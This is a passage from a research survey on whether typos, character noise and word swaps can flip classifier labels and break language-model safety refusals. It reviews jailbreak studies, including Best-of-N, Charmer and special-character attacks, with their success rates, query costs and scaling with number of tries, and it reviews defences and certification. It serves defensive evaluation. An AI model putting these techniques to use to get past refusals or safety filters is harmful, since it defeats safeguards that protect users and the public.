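The small HerBERT model held up best, though its performance dropped more when its training included translated texts. A larger model is therefore not necessarily harder to mislead. However, the errors were spread over fairly long texts, typically several hundred characters. On average they changed about 54 characters, or 8% of the text, and much of that change came from a single edit that removes every accent. A classifier can often recognise a harmful text from the words left intact, so an attacker who damages only the most important words would test it harder.

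Krasnodębska and colleagues argue that the errors left the meaning largely intact, citing a 97.6% similarity between HerBERT's representations of the original and altered texts. This is weak evidence because such scores can stay high even when random words replace the originals.

A classifier that scores well on a test set can also do poorly in use. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) compares several classifiers on 3,000 real Polish prompts. Only 32% of the texts that the published HerBERT classifier flagged were harmful, compared with 78% for the paper's own model of the same size. Each classifier had its own definition of harm. People checked only the flagged texts, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts each classifier missed.

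Wróbel and colleagues also tested their models on text altered in 15 ways, including missing accents, swapped letters and changed spacing. Their smaller model, with 124 million parameters, found 81% of the harmful content in the original texts and 62% in the altered ones. The larger model, with 443 million, fell from 84% to 69%. Both still labelled about 96% to 97% of the safe content as safe, almost the same as before.

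Damage to the text thus made these classifiers miss harmful content but caused hardly any false alarms, which helps an attacker. By contrast, with Mistral and the tweets, at least half of the flips under scanning errors were false alarms. *Bielik Guard* used general alterations, and Wróbel and colleagues state that they haven't tested more sophisticated attacks, so it is unknown how much further ranking the words by importance would lower the detection rate.

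## From a changed label to a broken refusal

Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that if small edits can change a model's labels, they might also get past its safety training. That inference needs five claims to be true:

- Small edits disturb how a model classifies a text.
- A refusal depends on recognising a harmful request in much the same way.
- A few words carry most of that recognition.
- Different models react to the same words, so a proxy can find them.
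- An edit can hide the request from the refusal but leave it clear enough to answer.

If one of these is false, small edits might still cause jailbreaks, but label flips would be poor evidence of it.

The claim about classification has the most support, from the label flips and the weakened safety classifiers in Polish. But edits can also cause false alarms, as they did when Mistral classified the tweets. A model that reacted to garbled requests the same way would refuse them more often.

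### How a refusal differs from a label

In some ways a refusal resembles a label. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added either an alarming word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word, such as "garden", to the same prompt and compared the model's hidden states just before its answer begins. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, different alarming words shifted this state in much the same direction. On new prompts with new words, larger shifts tended to go with larger rises in refusals (rank correlation 0.65). So the refusal depends partly on something like a single score at the end of the text, much as BERT's label depends on the state of one marker.

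But a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this happened in 90% of successful jailbreaks. It also cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that different jailbreaks bypass refusal through different mechanisms. In their own experiments on a Llama chat model, Kumar and Ahuja could restore the refusal by changing an average of six features of the model's internal state.

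A jailbreak therefore doesn't require the model to mislabel the request, and a model can read the text correctly and still make the wrong decision. Zhang and colleagues inserted unrelated alarming words into requests and kept the cases in which Qwen, when asked in a separate chat, could reliably identify the word that didn't belong. In those cases, its refusal rate still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position.

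### How much single words matter

Much of the evidence on how single words affect refusals comes from harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" contains the alarming word "kill" but is harmless. If refusals depended only on such words, a model would refuse this question.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares the two influences using four groups of 120 prompts: harmful or harmless, and with or without alarming wording. A logistic regression estimates how each property affects the probability $p$ of a refusal:

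$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 5.12\,h + 2.20\,s$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and $s$ is 1 for alarming wording. Harmful content multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^{5.12} \approx 167$, and alarming wording by about 9. If a model refuses 1% of harmless prompts with ordinary wording, alarming wording would raise that to 8%, harmful content to 63%, and both together to 94%.

The regression may understate the effect of wording, because it relies on a fixed list of alarming words. For example, a request for the best way to destroy a boss's car counts as containing none of them. The groups also come from different collections of prompts, which probably differ in other ways.

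Harmless wording can also trigger refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples. The wording that remains can still make a model refuse, because the model learned to associate it with harmful requests. An attacker who edits only the alarming words would leave these cues in place.

Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a single word changes. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. The ranges cover all eight models:

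| Change to the prompt | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Add an unrelated alarming word to a prompt the models had answered | +10 to +49 points |
| Replace the top-ranked word in a harmless prompt the model refused | −3 to −28 points |
| Replace an unimportant word in such a prompt | at most 2 points either way |
| Replace the alarming word in a harmful prompt the model refused | −8 to −23 points |

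The second and third rows show that ranking can find words that matter to a refusal. However, the comparison favors the ranking because the control used the least important word instead of a random one.

In the last row, which is the most relevant to jailbreaks, most refusals remained. That row covers only 64% of the harmful prompts. Another quarter had no synonym without a harmful association, and the rest failed technical checks. So one word often contributes substantially to a refusal, but rarely accounts for most of it.

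These experiments replaced words with other correctly spelled words. A misspelling might have less effect, because the model may infer the intended word and respond as usual.

### Whether models react to the same words

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, report that models largely agree on which prompts they refuse, with rank correlations often near 0.90 between scores computed from their internal states. This is weaker support for using a proxy than the correlations suggest, because the prompts included both harmful and harmless ones. If half were harmful, two models that ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one would have an expected correlation of 0.75, even if they ordered the prompts within each half at random. Models can also agree about whole prompts without reacting to the same words in them.

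Agreement about words is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave each word in a large vocabulary a score for how far it shifts a model's internal state towards refusal. The rank correlation of these scores between pairs of models ranged from 0.29 to 0.81 and was highest within the Qwen family. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models, so a proxy could find some words that push all of them towards refusal. However, the highest-scoring words are mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes, which a person could list without a proxy.

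The ranking also depends on the prompts used to measure it. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues made one ranking with harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse and another with harmless prompts that it normally answers. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words in the first but only 70% in the second. Changing the prompts can thus change a ranking as much as changing the model.

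They also tested how well one model's ranking predicts refusals by another. On each of the seven other models, they added 40 words to new prompts and measured the change in refusals. For five of the seven, the model's own ranking predicted the changes better than the Qwen model's ranking did. This was a hard test for the Qwen ranking, because the two rankings disagreed on 16 of the 40 words.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two Llama 2 chat models both gave the most weight to the words naming the harm, though to different degrees. It also found that jailbreaks built on one model often failed on the other.

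### Hiding a request without garbling it

The claim that the edits hide the request is the most doubtful. An attack meant to flip a label can succeed even if the model can no longer interpret the text. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model interprets the request well enough to answer it and does not refuse. When a model recovers the meaning of a misspelled word from its pieces, that meaning can trigger a refusal as well as inform an answer.

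An edit might meet both demands. If a model represents harm and refusal separately, an edit might weaken the refusal without changing how the model interprets the request. Zhang and colleagues found that in the Qwen model, a word's effect on refusal arises mostly in late layers, well after the model has processed the word, so an edit could in principle disturb that late step and leave the meaning intact. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so it may refuse a request 99 times and answer it once, even if it interprets the request correctly every time.

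It seems hard to satisfy both demands with a single edit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the alarming word in harmful prompts, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but the harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models may have stopped refusing but given safe advice. The new word may also have made the request milder without anyone noticing, since only language models checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. Counting only refusals would have made these edits look much more dangerous than they were.

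Adding more edits makes the conflict worse. *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (Shu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing letter edits and synonym swaps became less effective after a number of rounds of editing. In one example, a space turns "example" into "exam ple", and a later synonym swap turns that into "test ple". The paper even suggests using such edits as a defence.

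### Four tests of edited requests

Shu and colleagues and three other groups tested letter or word edits on requests that models should refuse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did so in an appendix to their Charmer paper. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each request many times with different random character noise, without ranking any words. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) tried invisible and look-alike characters, damaged words and encoded text on seven models.

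| Study | Targets | Sample | Tries | Judge | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, Guanaco 7B, Llama 2-Chat 7B | 50 requests | a search on the target | criterion from an earlier paper | 100%, 100%, 94% | none with unedited requests |
| Shu and colleagues, letter edits | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B | 7,000 prompts | up to 50 | GPT-4 | 37%, 28% | 29%, 23% unedited |
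| Shu and colleagues, synonyms | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B | 7,000 prompts | up to 50 | GPT-4 | 48%, 31% | 29%, 23% unedited |
| Hughes and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 159 requests | up to 10,000 | GPT-4o, then people | 89%, 78% | 0.6% for Claude with one unaltered try |
| Sarabamoun | seven open models | 10 requests | about 40, each counted separately | keywords, with some manual checks | 18.5% to 85.5% | none reported |

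These rates are not comparable. In the first four rows, a request or prompt counts as a success if any try works, whereas Sarabamoun reports the share of all tries that worked.

Charmer's 94% for Llama 2 is 47 of 50 requests. The edits averaged 3 characters for Vicuna, 5 for Guanaco and 28 for Llama 2, which is not a small change to a one-sentence request. Charmer also needs the target's output probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a proxy could have chosen the edits. On ordinary classification tasks, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that edits made against one small model transferred poorly to others. The best transfer rate was 55%, and on news topics every rate was below 10%.

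The study by Shu and colleagues, which edited prompts in rounds, comes closest to the proxy method because BERT chose which words to edit. But its 7,000 prompts combined 70 published jailbreak texts with 100 questions, so the edits adjusted existing jailbreaks instead of turning plain requests into jailbreaks. The study did not test edits to randomly chosen words or resend the same prompt unchanged.

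That second control matters a lot here. Letter edits raised GPT-3.5's rate from 29% to 37%, so about 11% of the prompts that failed at first worked within 50 rounds. Repetition alone would produce the same gain if an unchanged prompt had a 1 in 400 chance of working on each new try. Prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 often failed on Llama 2 13B and Google's Gemma.

**Random noise.** Hughes and colleagues did include a control for repetition. With 500 tries, the noisy requests succeeded for 24% of the sample on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper gives these as 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for sending the unaltered request 500 times. (The GPT-4o and Claude figures seem to be swapped, because they fit the paper's results for 100 and 10,000 tries much better the other way round.)

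Repeating a request with added noise therefore works much better than repetition alone, and this is the best evidence that character edits can break refusals. It doesn't support ranking words, because the noise falls in random places across the request. An attacker with enough tries evidently doesn't need a proxy. Ranking might reduce the number of tries, but none of the four studies compared ranked and random edits with the same budget.

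**Special characters.** The averages in Sarabamoun's study include text that the attacker encodes completely, which is not a small edit. When the attacker only reordered letters or split words, success rates ranged from 32% for GPT-OSS 20B to 86% for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The paper gives no results for the unaltered requests, which some models may also have answered, so it's impossible to tell how much the edits contributed. Its confidence intervals are narrow, such as 82.1% to 88.9% for Mistral 7B, but they appear to be calculated as if the roughly 400 tries per model were independent. Those tries all use the same ten requests, and another ten could give quite different rates.

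### Why many tries raise the rate

If each try on a request has a probability $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $N$ tries works is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Requests differ in how hard they are to jailbreak, so the success rate for a whole sample rises more gradually than this formula suggests. Suppose each try works 1% of the time on half of the requests and 0.01% of the time on the other half. The expected success rate is about 0.5% with one try, 32% with 100 and 82% with 10,000. Hughes and colleagues measured a similar pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the success rate was 41% after 100 noisy tries and 78% after 10,000. A model can therefore refuse well over 99% of individual tries and still have a very high attack success rate over many tries.

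Hughes and colleagues found that the rates roughly follow a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. When Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 tries on text, it predicted the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is a clean power law, and notes that averaging over requests with different chances of success is known to produce such curves. Whether it is a power law matters for predictions far beyond the measured number of tries, but either way the rate keeps rising over the tested range.

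A prompt that succeeds once is also unreliable as a jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, only about 20% of the answers were harmful. Someone who prepares edits on a proxy and submits them once should expect a success rate much closer to that of a single try than to the headline figure.

Whether 10,000 tries are realistic depends on the service. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 tries on GPT-4o at $9, so money was not a serious obstacle, but Chen and colleagues note that providers limit the number of queries and may suspend accounts after repeated failures.

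### Errors by the judge

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a judge that is accurate enough for single answers can be useless for a long search. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The false success rate is 0.1% with one try, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. With 10,000 tries, nearly every request would count as a jailbreak.

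For this reason, Hughes and colleagues had people review every answer that GPT-4o flagged. This removes false successes but can make the success rate too low, because the search stops at the flagged answer when more tries might have found a real jailbreak. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off after many tries.

Shu and colleagues checked 1,000 of GPT-4's judgments by hand and found no errors. The true error rate could still be about 0.3%, though it may be much lower. If GPT-4 mistook failed attempts for successes 0.3% of the time, about 14% of failed prompts would look successful after 50 rounds, which is more than the whole gain from letter edits.

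Keyword checks for refusals are less reliable when the request is garbled. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help" may count any other answer as a success, including a confused reply to text the model couldn't read. Sarabamoun combined keywords with other automatic checks and reviewed only the ambiguous cases by hand, so some of the reported successes may be confused replies.

Studies also differ in how harmful an answer must be to count as a success. Hughes and colleagues count any answer that gives information relevant to the harmful request, even if it is incomplete, although they describe most of their successes as comprehensive. A stricter standard would lower their success rate, and counting every answer that isn't a refusal would raise it.

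### Letter edits and whole-phrase rewriting

Many of the highest jailbreak rates come from methods that rewrite the whole prompt. These rates shouldn't count as evidence about typos or single-word swaps, but the categories in the literature make the two kinds of attack easy to confuse. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups character noise with ciphers and puzzles under prompt rewriting. It lists prompts written by other language models separately, with a reported success rate of up to 94% on GPT-4o.

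Shu and colleagues tested both kinds of change on the same prompts. On GPT-3.5, letter edits reached 37%, synonyms 48% and sentence rewriting 51%. On Llama 2 13B, the figures were 28%, 31% and 34%. They picked the sentences to rewrite at random, but for the other two methods they edited words that BERT had ranked as important. The amount of rewriting seems to have mattered more than the ranking, although rewriting a sentence changes many words at once.

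### Newer models

None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. The commercial models they tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The success rates of 78% and 89% are for models from 2024. Hughes and colleagues also tested Gemini with its optional safety filter switched off.

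In Sarabamoun's more recent tests of open models, size did not reliably predict resistance. DeepSeek-R1 8B had an average rate of 40%, compared with 78% for the 7B version and 78.5% for the 14B version. The best result, 18.5% for GPT-OSS 20B, shows that at least one open model of 2025 could refuse most of these altered requests. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals in current open models still depend partly on single words. Harmful answers increased only slightly in their study, which gives no reason to expect that swapping one word would reliably jailbreak these models.

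## Defences against small edits

Some defences hide the responses that an attacker uses to find the important words. They do not stop edits prepared on a proxy model, because that attacker sends the target model only the finished text. To resist those edits, a system has to repair the text or answer correctly despite the damage.

### Undoing the edits before the model reads them

Text normalisation converts unusual characters into standard ones before the tokenizer sees them. Khan and Akhil P tested two normalisers on Laya, the classifier that lost most of its right answers to invisible characters. They wrote the first knowing only a few kinds of edit, such as zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes. On twelve other Unicode edits, it reduced the share of lost answers from 34.9% to 23.7%. The second applies Unicode's own conversion rules and removes all invisible formatting characters.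 It reduced the share to 1.5%, but it was written with the list of test edits in mind. Neither measurably changed overall accuracy on clean text. Some scripts, such as Persian, need certain invisible characters, so a service for many languages can't delete them all.

Normalisation can't repair "dlul", because it consists of ordinary letters. For such typos, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, 2019) put a small network in front of the classifier to guess the intended words. The network reads each word as a first letter, a last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, and uses the neighbouring words as context. Swapping two inner letters has no effect because it doesn't change this description.

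Their attack tries every permitted edit to the inner letters of longer words and keeps the worst. These are BERT's accuracies on film-review sentences:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Open-source spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

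The recogniser in the last row replaces any word it can't identify with "a". Another version, which passes such words to a second recogniser trained on more text, got fewer words wrong (6.9% instead of 10.6%) but protected BERT slightly less, with 73.0% accuracy after one edit. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by noting that when many misspellings all become "a", an attacker has fewer distinct inputs to try on the classifier. But the replacement also deletes rare names, and in paraphrase detection it lowered accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%.

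*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea further by giving the same code to words that typos can confuse. For example, "aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt". If both words have the same code, the typo changes nothing, but the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "aunt". Putting all words in one group would make the classifier immune to typos but useless. The method therefore merges groups only while the gain in stability outweighs the lost distinctions.

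The sentence "the movie was miserable" has over 431 million versions with at most one typo per word. Encoding reduces most sentences to a handful of versions, so a program can test them all. Across six tasks, BERT with this encoding classified 71.3% of texts correctly in every permitted version. The figure was at most 35.3% with a typo corrector of the kind Pruthi and colleagues built, and at most 6.6% without any defence. The last two figures are upper limits because the attack tried only a small part of the possible typos.

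The defence lowered accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The robustness result covers only typos that leave a word's first and last letters in place, with at most one typo per word, so it does not extend to synonym swaps.

### Hiding the target's responses

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, add a little random noise, different on every run, to the numbers that pass between the target model's layers. This disturbs the importance scores that an attacker gets by querying the model. In one news text, the word with the highest importance score changed from "Airlines" to "Yesterday" when noise was added.

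This defence raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, and the attack's average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. Accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 92.1% to 91.9%, and running time increased by 2.6%. The defence gives a lot of protection with little loss of accuracy or speed, as long as the attacker depends on the target's responses.

But each noisy score varies around the original one, so an attacker could approximate the original score by averaging repeated queries. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it, nor did they test edits prepared on a proxy. The noise probably helps little against proxy edits, because noise weak enough to leave nearly all right answers unchanged should also leave most wrong answers unchanged. It might correct some answers that were only just wrong. A search that stops as soon as the label flips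 tends to produce such answers, but there is no particular reason for an edit prepared on a proxy to end up so close to the target's boundary.

Withholding confidence scores and limiting the number of queries have the same weakness.

### Voting over altered copies

A system can also run the model on several altered copies of a text and go with the majority. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this defence against jailbreaks. It randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each of $N$ copies of a prompt and gets an answer to each copy. A judge then decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

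If each copy independently has a probability $\alpha$ of producing a harmless answer, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it is 37%, which is lower than $\alpha$, so the vote makes the result worse.

Robey and colleagues built SmoothLLM to defend against attacks that append a string of odd characters to a request. These strings are fragile. On the two models the team tested, changing 10% of a string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. Misspelled requests may be fragile too, since the prompts that had worked for Hughes and colleagues mostly failed when sent again. However, those prompts were made with random character noise, and SmoothLLM adds much the same kind of noise to copies of a request. The added noise could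 make a single copy more likely to succeed as an attack, so the defence depends on most copies still failing.

This kind of voting looks less promising against label flips. If the review contains "dlul" instead of "dull", nearly every copy will contain "dlul" or a more garbled version. The defence also needs one model run per copy, and Robey and colleagues report a modest but noticeable loss of quality on ordinary tasks.

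### Guarantees within an edit distance

Most of these results depend on which attack the researchers ran, and a better one might do more damage. Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof. A classifier $f$ has a certified radius of $r$ at text $x$ if

$$f(\bar{x}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every text } \bar{x} \text{ within edit distance } r \text{ of } x.$$

The guarantee that the label stays the same holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier, but it is only useful if the original label was right.

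*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains such guarantees by deleting words. The system makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with probability $p$, classifies what is left and takes the most common label. It measures edit distance in whole words, so replacing or misspelling a word counts as one edit, however many characters change.

Suppose $p$ is 0.9, and 85% of the copies of a film review vote "negative" and 15% "positive". An attacker replaces four words. The chance that a copy loses all four is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, and those copies look just like copies of the original review. So the attacker can influence at most 34.4% of the votes. In the worst case, "negative" falls to 50.6% and "positive" rises to 49.4%, so the label stays the same. With five replaced words, up to 41% of the votes could switch from "negative" to "positive", which is enough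 to flip the label. The certified radius is therefore 4.

In general, with $\mu_1$ for the winning label's share of the votes and $\mu_2$ for the runner-up's,

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius also covers insertions and deletions. Because the system can only sample copies, it uses a cautious estimate of each share, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

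The formula also limits how far a guarantee can reach. At a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote certifies only six words. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves the classifier less text to work with. These are the results with RoBERTa:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with voting | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
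| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

TextFooler changes about 13 words in an IMDB review, but the typical guarantee covers only two. The voting also takes 1,000 model runs to predict a label and 4,000 more to compute the radius, which is feasible with a small classifier but hardly with a large commercial model.

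*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes more words from longer texts, which tolerate deletions better. Its guarantees cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more edited texts than earlier ones. At the rate in *CERT-ED*, where each additional word multiplied the number of covered texts by more than a million, that gain corresponds to four or five more words.

For safety filters, the distances are smaller still. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified language models that check whether a request is harmful. The average certified radius was 1.0 to 2.0 replaced tokens, depending on the model and method, or 2.3 to 3.8 replaced characters with SmoothLLM's kind of noise. Each request took a million samples. These results used a filter that raised an alarm at an average score of about 1 in 20,000. In a smaller comparison,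 raising this threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero.

Part of the limit comes from language itself, because a few edits can change what a text means. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that one can change an average of 2.1 tokens before a harmful request may stop being harmful. In a film review, replacing "dull" with "brilliant" is a single edit, but a classifier with a certified radius of 1 cannot change its label in response, so a large radius on a short review would be a defect.

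### Training on edited text and reading characters

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself more robust by training it on attacked texts with their correct labels. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes this from a variant that builds the disturbance into the loss function of a specific model.

Adversarial training has done little against typos. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy after one edit by only 1.2 points and lowered it after two, because the models didn't cope with attacks on new words. Khan and Akhil P found much the same with Laya. Training on character noise lowered the share of lost answers by 5.8 points for that kind of noise and 3.7 points for unfamiliar Unicode edits, compared with a model trained on the same number of extra but unedited texts. Training worked far better against inserted sentences that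 tell the model which option to choose. When it covered all four kinds of attack they had set aside for developing defences, the success rate of attacks with newly worded sentences fell from 33% to 3%. Such sentences have a lot in common, while each misspelling can produce different tokens.

Hoang and colleagues tested a BERT model trained with small disturbances to its word embeddings. Under TextFooler, a word-swap attack, its accuracy on IMDB was 28.9%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary BERT. It lost no accuracy on clean reviews and needed no extra computation in use. Adding noise between the layers raised accuracy under attack to 50.3%.

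With large models, the main obstacle to adversarial training is the computation needed to create new attacks throughout training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce it in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* by using a proxy made from the model itself. They score neurons by how much they affect the model's error, remove the least important quarter from part of each layer, and search for harmful disturbances on this smaller copy. They then train the full model on these disturbances, adjusting only a tiny share of its parameters. Together, the proxy and the limited parameter updates cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average.

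The lower-compute training gives less protection than full adversarial training. On film reviews, a strong attack that appends tokens succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 97% of the time without a defence, 2% after full adversarial training and 15% after the lower-compute version. The choice of which neurons to leave out of the proxy matters a great deal. In a smaller model, the attack succeeded 33% of the time when the proxy lacked the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons, but 95% when it lacked a random quarter. He and colleagues tested appended tokens, so their results may not carry over to misspelled words.

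Replacing the tokenizer is a more radical option. In comparisons by Tao and colleagues and by Altıntaş and colleagues, models that read single characters or bytes handled random or realistic typos somewhat better. But Pruthi and colleagues found that a small character-based network did worse than a similar word-based one against an attacker who searches for the most damaging typo. One edit cut the character-based network's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, and the word-based network's from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-based network treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word, while the character-based one reacts to each differently, so the attacker has more options. These networks are much simpler than current byte-based models, for which the gap may be a different size.

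### When the attacker knows about the defence

Chen and colleagues measured how much a defence's success depends on the attacker not knowing about it. They used an attack that appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and counted how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still refused. In one test, the attacker prepared the tokens on the undefended model. In the other, the attacker had full access to the defended system.

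| Defence | Refusals, attack unaware of the defence | Refusals, attack aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Random token replacement, then repair | 100% | 82% |
| Random token masking, then repair | 100% | 80% |

SmoothLLM kept 64% of refusals against the informed attack. Each figure comes from only 50 requests, and a program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

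The two fixed defences stopped all or nearly all attacks by attackers who didn't know about the defence, but none by attackers who did. Edits prepared on a proxy are similar to the first kind, so even a fragile defence may block them until attackers learn about it. The high figures for the random defences are probably too optimistic. Chen and colleagues point out that randomness makes a weakness harder for attackers to find but doesn't remove it, and that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

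A defence can also become less effective when the rules of the attack change. With Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, accuracy on film reviews stayed at 75.0% when each sentence had one typo. When Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word, the accuracy of a BERT model with the same kind of recogniser fell to 53.2%, even though the attack tried only a small part of the possible edits.

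### Ranked edits as a regression test

Developers can use the same edits to check whether a new version of a model has become easier to mislead. They rank the words in a set of texts with a proxy model, edit the top-ranked words, save the edited texts and run every version of the model on them. Because the edited texts stay the same, changes in the flip rate come from the model. Running four versions of each of 1,000 film reviews would cost about $5 at the January 2026 price for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

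The four versions are the original, one with the top-ranked words damaged, and two controls, one with the same damage to random content words and one with a meaningless change such as an added line break. Suppose a model's label flips on 9% of reviews with damaged top-ranked words, 7% with damaged random words and 3% with a line break. Then about 3 of the 9 percentage points reflect unstable answers, another 4 come from damaging any content words, and the ranking accounts for only 2. A developer who saw only the 9% might work on spelling, even though a third of the flips reflect unstable answers.

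Human annotators should also label the edited texts without seeing the originals. Pruthi and colleagues did this for 50 edited reviews that had fooled a model and 50 unedited ones. The annotators' labels matched the original sentiment for 48 of the edited reviews and 49 of the unedited ones, so almost all of the model's apparent errors were real.

A comparison of two model versions should use the same texts for both, and the flip rate should cover only those that both classify correctly before the edit. Otherwise the more accurate version's flip rate also includes harder texts that the other version misclassified. If 5% of 500 labels flip, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%, so a pass mark like the 5% that Chrabąszcz and colleagues used can't reliably decide close cases. Retraining also adds variation. When Khan and Akhil P repeated Laya's training with a different random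 seed, the success rates of their attacks changed by 1.1 points on average.

Developers also have to keep some kinds of edit out of training and any text-cleaning rules, because a system can learn the specific edits used to test it. Khan and Akhil P's narrower normaliser also deletes suspicious sentences. It reduced the success of the inserted-text attacks they designed it for by 72%, but reduced the success of newly worded ones by only 27%. A low flip rate also doesn't rule out weak points specific to the model, because a proxy chose the edits. Developers have full access to the model, so they can help find them by occasionally running the search on the model itself.
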